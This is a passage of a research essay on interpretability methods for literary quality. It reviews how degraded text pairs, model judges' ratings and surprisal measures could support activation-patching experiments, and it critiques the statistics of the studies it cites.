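Readers disagree more openly when the two texts are unrelated. I. A. Richards, a literary critic at Cambridge, gave undergraduates poems without their authors' names and published the conflicting responses in 1929 as *Practical Criticism*. The causes of misunderstanding he discussed include reading metaphor too literally and being distracted by metre. Both matter for degraded passages. For example, a reader who takes metaphors literally may well prefer the version without them.

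The Poetry Foundation's *once more into the steel cage* (2012) discusses a more recent classroom exercise, in which most of a teacher's students preferred verse by the pop singer Jewel to a poem by Rilke. The article points out that the students were reading David Ferry's English adaptation of Rilke, which Ferry himself would not call a translation. The poems differ in so many ways that the preference could reflect the subject, the difficulty or the translator. The older tests ruled out most of these explanations by comparing a poem with a spoiled copy of itself.

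Literary theory suggests a narrower way to spoil a passage, which is to remove its foregrounding. This is language that stands out from ordinary usage through unusual metaphor, sound patterning or odd syntax. In experiments with short stories in the 1990s, David Miall and Don Kuiken found that readers took longer over segments with more foregrounding and rated them as more striking. Willie van Peer had earlier tested the same theory on poems, and Frank Hakemulder later compared readers' responses to texts with and without these devices. These studies give good reason to expect that removing a metaphor will change how people read. They support labelling the spoiled copy as worse less directly, because a clumsy metaphor also slows readers down and strikes them as unusual.

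Readers also show their preferences outside experiments. *What Makes Literary Quotes Stand Out?* (Yazan, Akdağ and Dell'Anna) compares passages that Goodreads users shared as quotations with others of similar length from the same books. The dataset has 4,569 parallel entries, including quotations from older books and a non-literary baseline. Widely shared quotations tended to combine familiar words, emotional charge and unexpected arrangements of meaning.

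The finding about familiar words suggests that readers can love a sentence written in plain words, so simplifying a passage's vocabulary may not degrade it. The finding about emotion is hard to reconcile with Abbott and Trabue's test, in which added emotion made a poem worse. Both results can be true because an emotional sentence need not be insincere, but popular and expert taste may also differ here. The quotations are weak labels for patching because nobody said the other passages were bad, and the quotations differ from them in content and are more famous.

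### Repairing machine-written paragraphs

The reverse design starts with a flawed text and has a skilled writer improve it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) built the LAMP corpus (Language model Authored, Manually Polished) this way in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*. It contains 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, averaging about 200 words each. These were leading models in 2024 but are now well out of date, so the corpus shows how models wrote then.

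To find out what was wrong with such prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues first had eight writers edit 200 paragraphs and name each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 labels into seven categories: cliché, redundant exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward word choice, and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers with training in creative writing then made 8,035 edits across the full corpus. Awkward word choice accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, redundant exposition for 18%, and cliché for 17%.

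Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, which shows how far they agreed on the faults. The overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 when the category also had to match. Two writers marked exactly the same phrase, about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but one called it a cliché and the other called it redundant exposition. Both descriptions seem fair. For patching, this means that another writer may classify one writer's "cliché pairs" as "exposition pairs", so an experimenter shouldn't read too much into a component that responds to one category and not the other.

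The writers' agreement on which whole paragraph was better is more relevant to the label. Twelve of the writers ranked the raw machine text of a paragraph against a version edited by another writer and a version edited by a model, without knowing how each was produced. Three of them ranked each of 200 triplets. The writer's version came first in 65% of the rankings and had an average rank of about 1.5. The model's version averaged 1.99. The raw text averaged about 2.5 and came last in 60% of the rankings.

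So the edits made the paragraphs better on average, but individual judges often disagreed. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a value of 0.505 for Kendall's $W$, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. With three judges, random rankings would already give an average of 0.33. For $n$ judges the measure is related to the average correlation $\bar{r}$ between two judges' rankings by

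$$\bar{r} = \frac{nW - 1}{n - 1}$$

If the reported value describes the three judges of each triplet, $\bar{r}$ is (3 × 0.505 − 1) / 2, or about 0.26. That is rather low for people with similar training who had all worked with the same list of faults. Their shared training also raises a modern version of the Crimson's objection. Writing programmes teach students to cut exposition and avoid ornament, and the judges may have been rewarding writing that followed those lessons.

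The judges' raw scores differed even more than their rankings. When the writers rated the unedited paragraphs from 1 to 10, one writer's median was 7 and another's was 2. Chakrabarty and colleagues had to rescale each writer's scores before comparing them, a step that pairwise labels make unnecessary.

Later work by the same group used the edits to train reward models for writing quality and built a benchmark of expert judgements to test them. Using such a reward model as the readout for patching on the LAMP pairs would be circular, because it was trained to score the edited version of each pair higher. The next section covers how well other models judge such pairs.

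### Spoiled originals or repaired drafts

Spoiled originals give more reliable labels than edited drafts, at least when a competent person does the spoiling and trained readers check the result. Rigg's experts chose the original about 90% of the time, while the writers ranked the edited paragraph first only 65% of the time. The 65% figure may slightly understate how often the writers preferred the edited paragraph to the raw text, because the edited paragraph had two rivals and could have beaten the raw text without ranking first. The gap still makes sense, because someone who sets out to ruin a stanza can make it as bad as necessary, while an editor working on a competent draft may improve it only slightly.

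The large gap in quality between a poem and its spoiled version makes the label certain, but the changes that create it also alter other things. The spoiled "Fog" gains a question, an Echo that answers it and an "all-seeing Eye". Edits to a draft can be much smaller. One writer replaced "the sky seemed to hover" with "the sky hovered", and the two versions are close to a minimal pair. About 70% of the LAMP edits other than deletions preserved the meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. In some of the others, the writer invented new material. One replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words with the information that a character hadn't told people her boyfriend was black. Deletions were more than twice as common as insertions, so an experimenter would need to check for differences in length.

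However, the label for a single edit taken from a LAMP paragraph is weaker than the label for the whole paragraph. The judges ranked whole paragraphs, with about eight edits each, and never compared the two versions of a single phrase. One writer's judgment is the only evidence that "hovered" is better than "seemed to hover".

Repaired drafts avoid the problem of fame. No model of 2024 could have memorised the paragraphs as literature, although the corpus is public and newer models may have trained on it. But the worse version is always the one that a machine wrote without human help, which isn't true of spoiled originals. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the machine-written paragraphs, and phrases like "a mix of" were common in them but almost absent from the human-written paragraphs that inspired the prompts. Patching might therefore identify components that recognise machine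 prose, as the BERT experiment on news articles did, without identifying any that respond to quality.

Combining the two designs would probably produce the most reliable pairs. A skilled writer would spoil little-known human prose in small steps, and trained readers who don't know which version is the original would judge every pair. The judgments of Rigg's experts suggest that three readers could be enough when the damage is obvious, but the disagreement among the LAMP writers suggests that changes as small as a single verb would require many more.

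## How model judges score degraded passages

Patching can't work unless the model rates the degraded copy lower than the original, even if trained readers agree that the copy is worse. The recovery score is divided by the gap between the model's two ratings, so the gap has to be large, repeatable and caused by the writing. Birger Moëll of Uppsala University measured such gaps in *What is Good?*, the study of hand-degraded classics mentioned earlier.

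### Five passages and six kinds of damage

The passages come from *Beloved*, *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, *Mrs Dalloway*, *The Great Gatsby* and *1984*. Besides the vocabulary, rhythm and imagery edits already described, Moëll made a "voice" edit, which rewrites the passage in neutral prose, and a "structure" edit, which simplifies and fragments the sentences. A sixth version combines all five edits. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, rated every version on a ten-point scale. Moëll repeated this five times, then had QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family, rate the same texts once.

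| Edit | Mean loss, DeepSeek R1 (five runs) | Mean loss, QwQ (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All five combined | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The originals scored 9 or 10, and both models took off only about half a point for plainer words or missing imagery. On average, QwQ took off more for the voice edit than for the combined version, even though the combined version includes the voice edit. But a connection error left the voice edit of Fitzgerald's passage unscored, and the two averages would be equal if QwQ had taken off one point for it.

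The losses also varied a great deal between authors.

| Author | Losses reported for DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|
| Woolf | Voice 5.7 |
| Fitzgerald | Structure 6.2, rhythm 5.4 |
| García Márquez | Structure 2.8, the largest from any single edit |
| Morrison | Voice 1.7, vocabulary 0.5, rhythm 0.2, combined 6.4 |
| Orwell | Voice 0.4 |

DeepSeek R1's written reasoning often listed precise vocabulary as a strength of good passages, yet its scores hardly changed when plainer words replaced the precise ones. Experimenters therefore shouldn't choose edits based on the reasons a judge gives.

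### Five texts, not twenty-five

About half of each large average loss comes from a single passage. The voice edits lowered the five passages' scores by a total of about 11.7 points per run, and Woolf's passage accounted for 5.7 of those. Without her passage, the average voice loss falls from 2.3 to 1.5. Without Fitzgerald's, the average loss falls from 2.8 to 1.9 for structure and from 2.0 to 1.1 for rhythm.

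Moëll reports p-values below 0.001 for every edit, but calculates them as if 25 scores of five texts were 25 independent observations. The study uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which measures how often such consistent losses would occur if gains and losses were equally likely. With 25 independent losses, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^{25}$, or $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$, exactly the value reported for the combined edit. With five independent passages, the smallest possible value is $2/2^{5}$, or about 0.06, so the result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold however large the losses were.

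*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every rerun gives identical results, so adding reruns can make the p-value as small as one likes without adding information. Moëll's data are close to this, since four of the five literary originals in a wider benchmark received the same score in every run. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the number of responses.

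DeepSeek R1 reliably marked down these copies across repeated runs. That result is useful for patching the same five passages, but it's weak evidence about how models rate rhythm or voice in general.

The ranking of the edits is also difficult to interpret because they differ in size. In the opening of *Beloved*, the vocabulary edit replaces two words with plainer synonyms, while the voice edit rewrites every sentence. A complete rewrite might lower the score more than two synonyms do even if it preserved the voice, and the study has no neutral paraphrase to measure this effect. The size of the same edit also varies between passages. Morrison's opening sentence is only three words long, so the rhythm edit, which breaks the passage into short sentences, changes little. This probably explains why it lowers the score by only 0.2.

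Some edits change more than the feature they are named after. The printed vocabulary version of *Beloved* also drops a clause about the children, and the voice version adds that the house is haunted. Dropping the clause could by itself affect the score, because it shortens the passage and length affects how models judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of small open models on pairs of short stories. When asked which story was better, the fully trained OLMo-2 model favoured shorter stories and the fully trained Zephyr model favoured longer ones.

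Moëll had no human ratings of the copies, and model scores can be a poor substitute. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 subjective scales. The rank correlation was above 0.30 on only one scale, and was 0.01 for surprise. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement in *BridgeAlign*, a method for training models on humanities texts. Two models matched the majority human rating 86% and 91% of the time on more than 400 model-written documents. But those documents varied widely in quality, and agreement is easier when the differences are large.

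### Overlapping edits and the bottom of the scale

Moëll's rhythm and structure edits both shorten sentences. They lowered the score of Fitzgerald's passage by similar amounts, 5.4 and 6.2 points, as one would expect if both broke up the same long sentences. If patching a component restored the rating in both pairs, the two results might therefore count as only one confirmation.

The overlap between the rhythm and structure edits also affects how we interpret the combined version. The five separate losses add up to 8.1 points, but making all five edits together lowered the score by only 5.6. Moëll attributes the difference to a floor, since a passage already near the bottom of the scale can't fall much further. Fitzgerald's losses couldn't have added up, because rhythm and structure alone total 11.6 points and the scale allows a loss of at most nine. But the combined copies scored between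 2 and 5, so most still had room to fall, and counting the same damage twice would produce a similar gap. If we leave out the rhythm edit as a duplicate of the structure edit, the other four losses add up to 6.1, which is close to 5.6.

A floor would also make components that lower the rating hard to detect by patching, because a patch can raise a copy rated 2 by eight points but lower it by only one. Zhang and Nanda had this problem in their experiments with names. The original name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. With probability as the readout, they missed one of two heads that work against the right answer, but they found both with other readouts, including the logit difference. Noising has the opposite problem with originals rated 9 or 10, because a patch can raise their scores by at most one point.

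Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, took more care to damage one quality at a time. They started with 26 good responses from an English writing exam for college students in Taiwan. A model produced 104 degraded copies, each worse on one criterion, such as grammar or cohesion. Two trained graders, working separately, identified the intended criterion every time.

Huang and colleagues then averaged the difference between a grading model's internal states for the original essays and for their degraded copies. This gave them a steering vector for each criterion, which they added to the model's states while it graded degraded essays. If the vocabulary vector were specific to vocabulary, it should raise the scores of essays with damaged vocabulary more than the grammar vector does. Across 25 models, the matching vector raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched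 one, about 2% of the effect.

The edits themselves may partly explain the overlap between vectors. In the shortest writing task, the vectors for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable, and Huang and colleagues note that introducing one kind of error can also introduce some of another. However, when they removed what each pair of vectors had in common, the remainders still worked about equally well: the matching one raised the score by 0.19 points more than a random vector did, and the mismatched one by 0.18. The models therefore seem to have a fairly general mechanism for raising or lowering a score, which many kinds of damage affect.

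This is more encouraging for finding components that respond to overall quality than for finding separate ones for imagery and rhythm. But the strongest vector was for spelling and punctuation, which have little to do with literary quality. The models also had no instruction training, and most agreed only modestly with human graders, so a better judge might separate the criteria more clearly.

### Famous passages

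All five of Moëll's passages are famous, and DeepSeek R1 often recognized them. In the wider benchmark of 30 texts, which ranged from novels to forum posts, it identified the sources of four of the five literary passages in its reasoning. Three of those four were later degraded for the main experiment. The four it identified scored 9.5 on average, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8.

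Moëll wrote imitations of the five authors, with new characters and subjects, to test whether recognition raises scores. Over five runs, the imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. But the originals are better written, as Moëll acknowledges, so the gap could come from recognition, merit or both. Fame alone doesn't explain the scores, since the imitation of Morrison averaged 9.0 and the imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro only 5.8.

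Moëll also argues that the judge did not rely on reputation, because it did not give the degraded copies high scores. This assumes that the judge recognised the copies as easily as the originals. An edit that removes Woolf's voice may also remove the clues that identify her, so the score may fall partly because the passage no longer seems to be by a famous author.

Whether a copy stays recognisable probably depends on how many of the original words it keeps. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to name the title and author of short passages from 20 novels. On average, the models correctly identified about 64% of the English passages. Shuffling the words in published translations reduced accuracy by only 7%. A copy with a few synonyms is therefore likely to remain recognisable, and the original's reputation may keep its score high. A full rewrite may lose that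 advantage. This could help explain why the vocabulary edits lowered scores so little and the voice edits so much. It doesn't explain the drop in Fitzgerald's score after the rhythm edits very well, because breaking up sentences should leave most of the words in place.

The judge's scores in *What is Good?* may partly measure how far a passage is from a known text. The judge wrote that the neutral version of Woolf "loses the intimate, psychological immediacy that defines the style", and that García Márquez's magic "survives even crude simplification". Both comments compare the copy with something better. Unless the prompt revealed that the text was a simplified copy, the judge was probably comparing it with an original it recalled from training.

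Authorship labels can change a model's choice even when the text stays the same. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, paired passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with versions by GPT-4. They asked 13 models which passage in each pair better matched a given style. The models chose GPT-4's version 30% of the time with correct labels and 64% with the labels swapped. The same swap changed human readers' choices by 14 percentage points. The effect persisted when the labels mentioned only human or AI authorship, so it doesn't show how much models would favor Woolf's name over an unknown novelist's.

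In a patching experiment, a component that recognises *Mrs Dalloway* could restore a degraded copy's rating just as effectively as a component that responds to the novel's style. Small open models, which are easier to patch, recognise books too. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B named the author of 33% of the excerpts in one literary dataset. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recovered large amounts of text from classics and popular modern books, including works by Fitzgerald and J. K. Rowling.

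Moëll recommends that future tests use accomplished but non-canonical authors. Obscurity matters more than recency, since recent work can still be well known. The contemporary English passages in *Calibrated Surprise*, for example, include work by Stephen King. Unpublished writing is safer, and *Poller* (2026), a study of how well models understand poetry, used 40 unpublished poems by five professional Chinese poets.

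### When the gap is too small

The small losses in Moëll's results are a serious problem for patching. In the wider benchmark, DeepSeek R1's score for the same text varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 0.33. If a patch had no effect, but the patched copy happened to score 0.33 points higher than the unpatched one, the recovery score would be 0.33 / 2.78, or 0.12, for the structure edit and 0.33 / 0.41, or 0.80, for the vocabulary edit. In the vocabulary case, a useless head would seem to restore most of the lost quality.

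If the two scores vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.33 × √2, or 0.47. Dividing this by the mean loss gives the spread of recovery scores that patches with no effect would produce.

| Edit | Spread of recovery scores from a useless patch | Runs to average for a spread of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1.14 | 130 |
| Imagery | 0.83 | 70 |
| Rhythm | 0.23 | 6 |
| Voice | 0.20 | 4 |
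| Structure | 0.17 | 3 |
| Combined | 0.08 | 1 |

These figures are optimistic because they treat the average loss as exact and the same for every passage. In Moëll's first run, the vocabulary edits caused no average loss, which would have made the denominator zero. Rules of thumb based on the gap also fail. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patch that produces unusual internal states as a likely false result if its effect reaches a tenth of the original gap. For the vocabulary edit, that threshold is only 0.04 points, far less than the random variation.

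Ratings like these make vocabulary and imagery edits nearly unusable, even though synonym swaps are the easiest edits to patch because they can keep the tokens aligned. Replacing more words in each passage should widen the rating gap without losing the alignment, but it would make the pair less minimal.

A less noisy readout would help too. Huang and colleagues didn't have their models write out a score. They took the logits of the digits at the point where the score would appear, converted them to probabilities and calculated the average:

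$$\text{expected score} = \sum_d d \, p(d)$$

If a model gives 8 a probability of 0.4 and 9 a probability of 0.6, the expected score is 8.6. A patch that moves 0.05 of probability from 8 to 9 raises the expected score to 8.65, while the most likely score stays at 9. Computing the expected score takes one pass through the model and no random sampling. This method suits a model that answers immediately better than DeepSeek R1, whose score depends on the reasoning it has just written. But the expected score becomes less sensitive near the ends of the scale, so Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use several readouts also applies here.

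Measuring a judge's preference precisely does not help if the question is poorly chosen. Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were in random order, and read each judge's preference from the probabilities of the two answer letters. When asked which text was better, all seven judges preferred the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, the two base models still passed, but all five models with further training failed. Four of them mostly answered "A" regardless of which text came first, and the fifth preferred the scrambled text 87% of the time.

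A readout based on "creative" would therefore have almost no gap in some of these models and a reversed gap in another. In the reversed case, a recovery score of 1 would mean that patching in states from the real story had lowered the copy's rating to the real story's level. Moëll used only one evaluation prompt, so we don't know how much the losses depend on its wording.

Models may also miss some kinds of damage completely. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) inserted continuity errors into stories, and the leading models of the time struggled to detect them. Newer models may do better. But a judge that misses a plot hole will give the original and degraded versions similar scores, so there will be no meaningful score difference for patching to restore.

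It makes sense to measure the difference in score between each original and its degraded copy before patching, and to discard pairs where the difference is below a minimum. Peng and colleagues do the reverse when they build training data. They have a model reduce a text's literary diversity, emotion, thematic depth and creativity, then keep the copies that score within a set margin of the original. These close pairs teach a model fine distinctions, but they would make recovery scores very unstable.

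Some pairs selected for wide gaps in their ratings will qualify by luck. Nik Khah and Bahreini selected story pairs for a wide difference in predictability, and about a third of that difference disappeared when they measured it on parts of the stories they hadn't used for the selection. An experimenter who selects pairs by their ratings should measure the gap again in new runs and use the second measurement as the denominator.

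## How probable models find original and degraded passages

A model may rate a degraded passage lower because its words are unusually easy or hard to predict, not because the writing is worse. This is the most serious rival explanation for any patching result. An experimenter can often damage a passage without changing its length or grammar, but replacing any word changes the probabilities. Because language models learn to predict words, information about how expected each word was is probably present throughout the network, and a patch can transfer it.

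The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a token. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. The average over a passage of $n$ tokens is

$$\bar{s}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Suppose a model gives "crystal" a probability of 1/8 after "Her reasons were", and then gives "clear" a probability of 1/2. If each word is one token, "crystal clear" averages (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 bits per token. If a scrambled version has "crystal hungry" instead, and "hungry" has a probability of 1/2048, or 11 bits, the average rises to 7 bits. Both phrases are bad writing, but "crystal clear" is much easier to predict.

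### Clichés, fresh metaphors and nonsense

Tests on metaphors support this contrast, though not perfectly. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) compared the surprisal of metaphorical words in fiction, news, academic writing and conversation with people's ratings of how novel each metaphor was. To "attack" an argument is a conventional metaphor, for example, while "arrested" water is a novel one. Surprisal and novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.42, depending on the model. In random pairs of one novel and one conventional metaphor, the novel one had the higher surprisal 74 to 82% of the time. Replacing a fresh metaphor with a stock one should therefore usually make a passage more predictable, with many exceptions.

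High surprisal doesn't distinguish a good metaphor from a meaningless one. Momen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which BERT tended to give novel metaphors lower probabilities than conventional ones, but the difference between novel metaphors and nonsense was unclear. A nonsensical image, such as a bowl that wears away rain, may therefore be hard to tell from a daring one by probability alone.

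The relationship also depends on whose idea of quality one uses. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) compared the perplexity of different groups of novels. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so the two measures rank texts in the same order. Canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates had the highest perplexity, while bestsellers and books with high Goodreads ratings were below average.

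However, a model's judgment of quality may not follow probability closely. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether small judge models preferred the more predictable of two intact stories when asked which was better. Only the base version of OLMo-2 had a clear preference, which amounted to about two percentage points for an average pair. They also cite research in which judges scored predictable text higher than human raters did, so the question remains open. The stories in their average pair differed by only about 0.6 bits per token, whereas scrambling a literary image can change the surprisal of a single word by far more.

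### Surprisal with and without context

Bo Zou and Chao Xu try to solve the problem of the two directions in *Calibrated Surprise*. They argue that good writing is surprising on its own but fits its context closely, as a punchline is absurd until one has heard the set-up. A cliché is predictable with or without context, and nonsense is surprising either way. They therefore measure how much the preceding text $c$ lowers the average surprisal of a passage $x$:

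$$\hat{I} = \bar{s}(x) - \bar{s}(x \mid c)$$

If earlier sentences raised the probability of "crystal" from 1/8 to 1/2, the average for "crystal clear" would fall from 2 bits to 1, and $\hat{I}$ would be 1 bit per token.

Zou and Xu applied this to the 20 passages that a professional writer had degraded for them. They used Qwen1.5-7B, a small and now dated model. They chose its base version because chat training can distort probabilities. The model processed each passage once alone and once after all the text that came before it, which was about 70,000 characters for one English passage.

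Context lowered surprisal more for the original than for the degraded version in all 20 pairs. The average reduction was 0.689 bits per token for the originals and 0.320 for the degraded versions.

| | Original, bits per token | Degraded, bits per token | Pairs where the degraded version was more surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 4.33 | 4.27 | 10 of 20 |
| With context | 3.64 | 3.95 | 14 of 20 |
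| Reduction from context | 0.69 | 0.32 | |

Without context, surprisal doesn't separate the originals from the degraded versions. Zou and Xu say that the degraded version was more surprising in "a small number" of pairs, but by their own figures it was half of them. They suggest this happens because degrading a passage sometimes introduces jarring words. The degraded version was less surprising in 6 of the 8 English pairs but more surprising in 8 of the 12 Chinese ones. Adding context made the Chinese pairs more consistent, with the degraded version more surprising in 10 of the 12, but the English pairs split four to four.

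An experimenter therefore can't use a passage's log-probability to measure its quality. In half of these 20 pairs, the degraded passage has a higher log-probability than the original, and the average difference across all 20 is close to zero.

The reduction from context is much more consistent, and chance is not a plausible explanation for it. The pairs aren't fully independent, because one author wrote 7 of the 12 Chinese passages. But even counting each of the 13 authors only once, the probability that all 13 results would be in the same direction by chance is 1 in 4,096.

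### Why the originals fit better

An original may fit its context better than a rewrite simply because its author wrote it for that context. Only two of the 20 pairs are public, and both contain changes that would make the rewrite fit less well whether or not they made the writing worse.

One passage is a scene by Stephen King in which an activist asks her injured assistant to appear onstage. The original is in the present tense ("Kate says") and the degraded version is in the past ("Kate said"). If the preceding chapters are in the present tense, the model will give the past-tense verbs lower probabilities purely because the tense has changed. The original also mentions the assistant's red eyes and irritated skin, which result from an attack earlier in the book, while the degraded version says only that she looks worn out.

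In the other pair, from a story by the Chinese writer A Yuan, the narrator realises that her friend has invented a boyfriend. The original lists things the friend has said about him, including a lecture and a stay at a hot-spring inn. A model predicts these details more easily because it has already read about them. The degraded version omits the list, and the narrator decides that the boyfriend had probably gone to the bathroom. This version is duller, but it also has different content and fewer references to earlier events.

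References to earlier events are part of what makes the A Yuan passage good, so removing them does lower its quality. But $\hat{I}$ rises with repetition of any kind. If a passage were an exact copy of the previous paragraph, its surprisal in context would fall close to zero, and $\hat{I}$ could reach about 4 bits per token, several times the average for the originals. An experimenter who used $\hat{I}$ as a patching readout might therefore mostly find attention heads that copy names and phrases from earlier in the text.

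To help separate the effect of quality from that of rewriting, another skilled writer could reword each passage as heavily as the degraded version does while keeping it equally good. If context lowered the surprisal of this neutral version by only 0.32 bits, the experiment would have detected rewriting. A reduction of 0.69 bits would make the case for quality much stronger. Zou and Xu report no such comparison.

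Memorisation could also contribute, as it could to the ratings of famous passages. A model trained on a novel might recall a passage better after reading the pages before it. Full recall seems unlikely, because a memorised passage would average near 0 bits per token, and the originals still averaged 3.64 in context, equivalent to a probability of about 8% for each token. Partial memorisation is harder to rule out, since it would only have to account for the average difference of 0.37 bits.

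Zou and Xu acknowledge that they use a model's probabilities as a stand-in for an ideal reader's, but claim that this can only make them underestimate the true difference. This contradicts their own list of exceptions, which includes rare expressions for which the measure may be too high. The experiment is good evidence that $\hat{I}$ distinguishes this writer's degraded versions from the originals, but much weaker evidence that it measures literary quality.

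### Professional writers and models

A larger study, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), found the opposite relationship between quality and dependence on context. It used stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops. Each of 28 models received a story up to a given sentence and wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored both its own continuation and the author's sentence.

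The authors' sentences had two to four times the surprisal of the models' continuations. Most of this gap came from models scoring their own writing, which is easy for them to predict. When Sui had a separate model score the continuations from four of the models, the authors' sentences had only 2 to 16% more surprisal. Patching would have the same problem if the model under study had also written the degraded passages, because they would be predictable to it whatever their quality. A human or an unrelated model should therefore write them.

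Sui then compared surprisal with scores from a reward model that Chakrabarty's group had trained on experts' preferences. The average rank correlation was 0.07 for the authors' sentences and 0.11 for the models' continuations. Squaring these figures gives a shared variance of about 1% or less. For the authors' sentences in *The New Yorker*, the correlation was 0.02 and wasn't significant with any of the 28 models. The paper's appendix describes the link between uncertainty and quality as "modest", which is more accurate than the conclusion's description of it as strong.

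There was also some evidence of a best level of surprisal. For the authors' sentences in the workshop stories, 79% of the models gave a curve in which quality rose with surprisal, peaked about two standard deviations above the average, and then fell. This would fit the idea that clichés are too predictable and nonsense is too surprising. But the curve explained less than 1% more of the variation in quality than a straight line did, and it didn't appear for the authors' sentences in *The New Yorker*. Sui suggests that those stories are already near the best level. The reward model may also be unable to distinguish one professionally edited story from another.

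Dependence on context, which Sui calculates in the same way as $\hat{I}$ but with natural logarithms, correlated negatively with quality, at −0.11 for the sentences of *New Yorker* authors and −0.08 for those of four small models. When the separate model did the scoring, context helped it less with the authors' sentences (1.31 units per token) than with the models' continuations (1.73 to 1.93). A higher $\hat{I}$ therefore does not always mean better writing.

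The two results may be compatible, because Zou and Xu compared two versions of one passage and Sui compared different sentences. A safe continuation that repeats the obvious names and facts will depend heavily on context without being good. A rewrite made without regard to the context will depend on it less and usually be worse.

Two features of Sui's design also make the negative correlation hard to interpret. The reward model scored each sentence together with the preceding text, a total of 150 to 400 words, so most of the score presumably came from words outside the sentence. Sentence length could matter too. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict without context, so short texts have high average surprisal just because they are short. The one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2 nats, or about 9 bits, per token. Short sentences will therefore seem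 to gain a lot from context, which would produce a negative correlation if the reward model prefers passages with longer sentences. In passages of several hundred tokens, like those of Zou and Xu, the first few tokens have little effect on the average.

### Pairing a cliché with a scrambled image

Surprisal can't serve as a measure of quality, but degradations that lower it and degradations that raise it are both useful for testing components. In "Rain had worn the step to a shallow bowl", replacing "to a shallow bowl" with "as smooth as glass" should lower the surprisal, and changing the sentence to "Bowl had worn the rain to a shallow step" should raise it. Readers would presumably prefer the original to either. The experimenter patches the same component from the original into each degraded copy and records the change in the model's rating.

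| What the component responds to | Cliché pair | Scrambled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable text, by raising the rating | Rating falls | Rating rises |
| Surprising text, by raising the rating | Rating rises | Rating falls |
| Quality, by raising the rating | Rating rises | Rating rises |

The original is more surprising than the cliché and less surprising than the scrambled image, so a component that only follows probability must have opposite effects in the two pairs. A component that responds to quality should raise the rating in both.

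Many components will probably respond to both properties, and the two pairs can also separate a mixture. Suppose the effect of a patch is $E = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s$, where $\Delta q$ is how much better the original is according to readers and $\Delta s$ is how much more surprising it is. In an invented case, readers consider the edits equally damaging, so $\Delta q$ is 1 in both pairs. The cliché lowers surprisal by 0.5 bits and the scrambling raises it by 2. If the patch raises the rating by 0.30 in the cliché pair and by 0.05 in the scrambled pair, then

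$$a + 0.5b = 0.30, \qquad a - 2b = 0.05$$

which gives $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.10$. Patching this component has a small effect in the scrambled pair because its response to surprisal cancels most of its response to quality. With real data, the experimenter would estimate $a$ and $b$ from many pairs and would have to check that the effects are roughly linear.

The test works only if the edits move surprisal in the intended directions. In the experiment with Qwen1.5-7B, half of the degraded passages were more surprising than the originals when the model was given them alone, even though they were deliberately formulaic. The experimenter should therefore measure the surprisal of every pair in the model to be patched, with the same context as in the patching runs, and set aside any cliché that is less predictable than the phrase it replaced.

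A component could still pass this test without responding to quality. If it lowered the rating whenever surprisal was far from some middle level, as the sweet-spot idea suggests, restoring the original would raise the rating in both pairs. The same would happen if the passage were famous and the component recognised the original.

Degraded passages with the same average surprisal as their originals would reveal the component that favors a middle level of surprisal, because patching it should then have little effect. Such passages seem feasible to write. In 4 of Zou and Xu's 20 pairs, including the Stephen King scene, the two versions' average surprisal in context differed by no more than about 0.05 bits per token. But one startling word among many predictable ones can give the same average as mild surprise throughout, so the experimenter should also compare the two versions token by token.

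## Comparing activations on literary and inferior prose

An experimenter can look for signs of quality inside a model without a degraded copy of each passage. They can instead run the model on good prose and on worse prose, and find the neurons or directions whose average activity differs. They then ablate or amplify these while the model writes, and check how the output changes. The two texts don't have to line up word by word, so this works even where rewriting has moved or replaced most of the words. But two separate texts usually differ in many more ways than a passage and its degraded copy do.

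### Melville and an imitation

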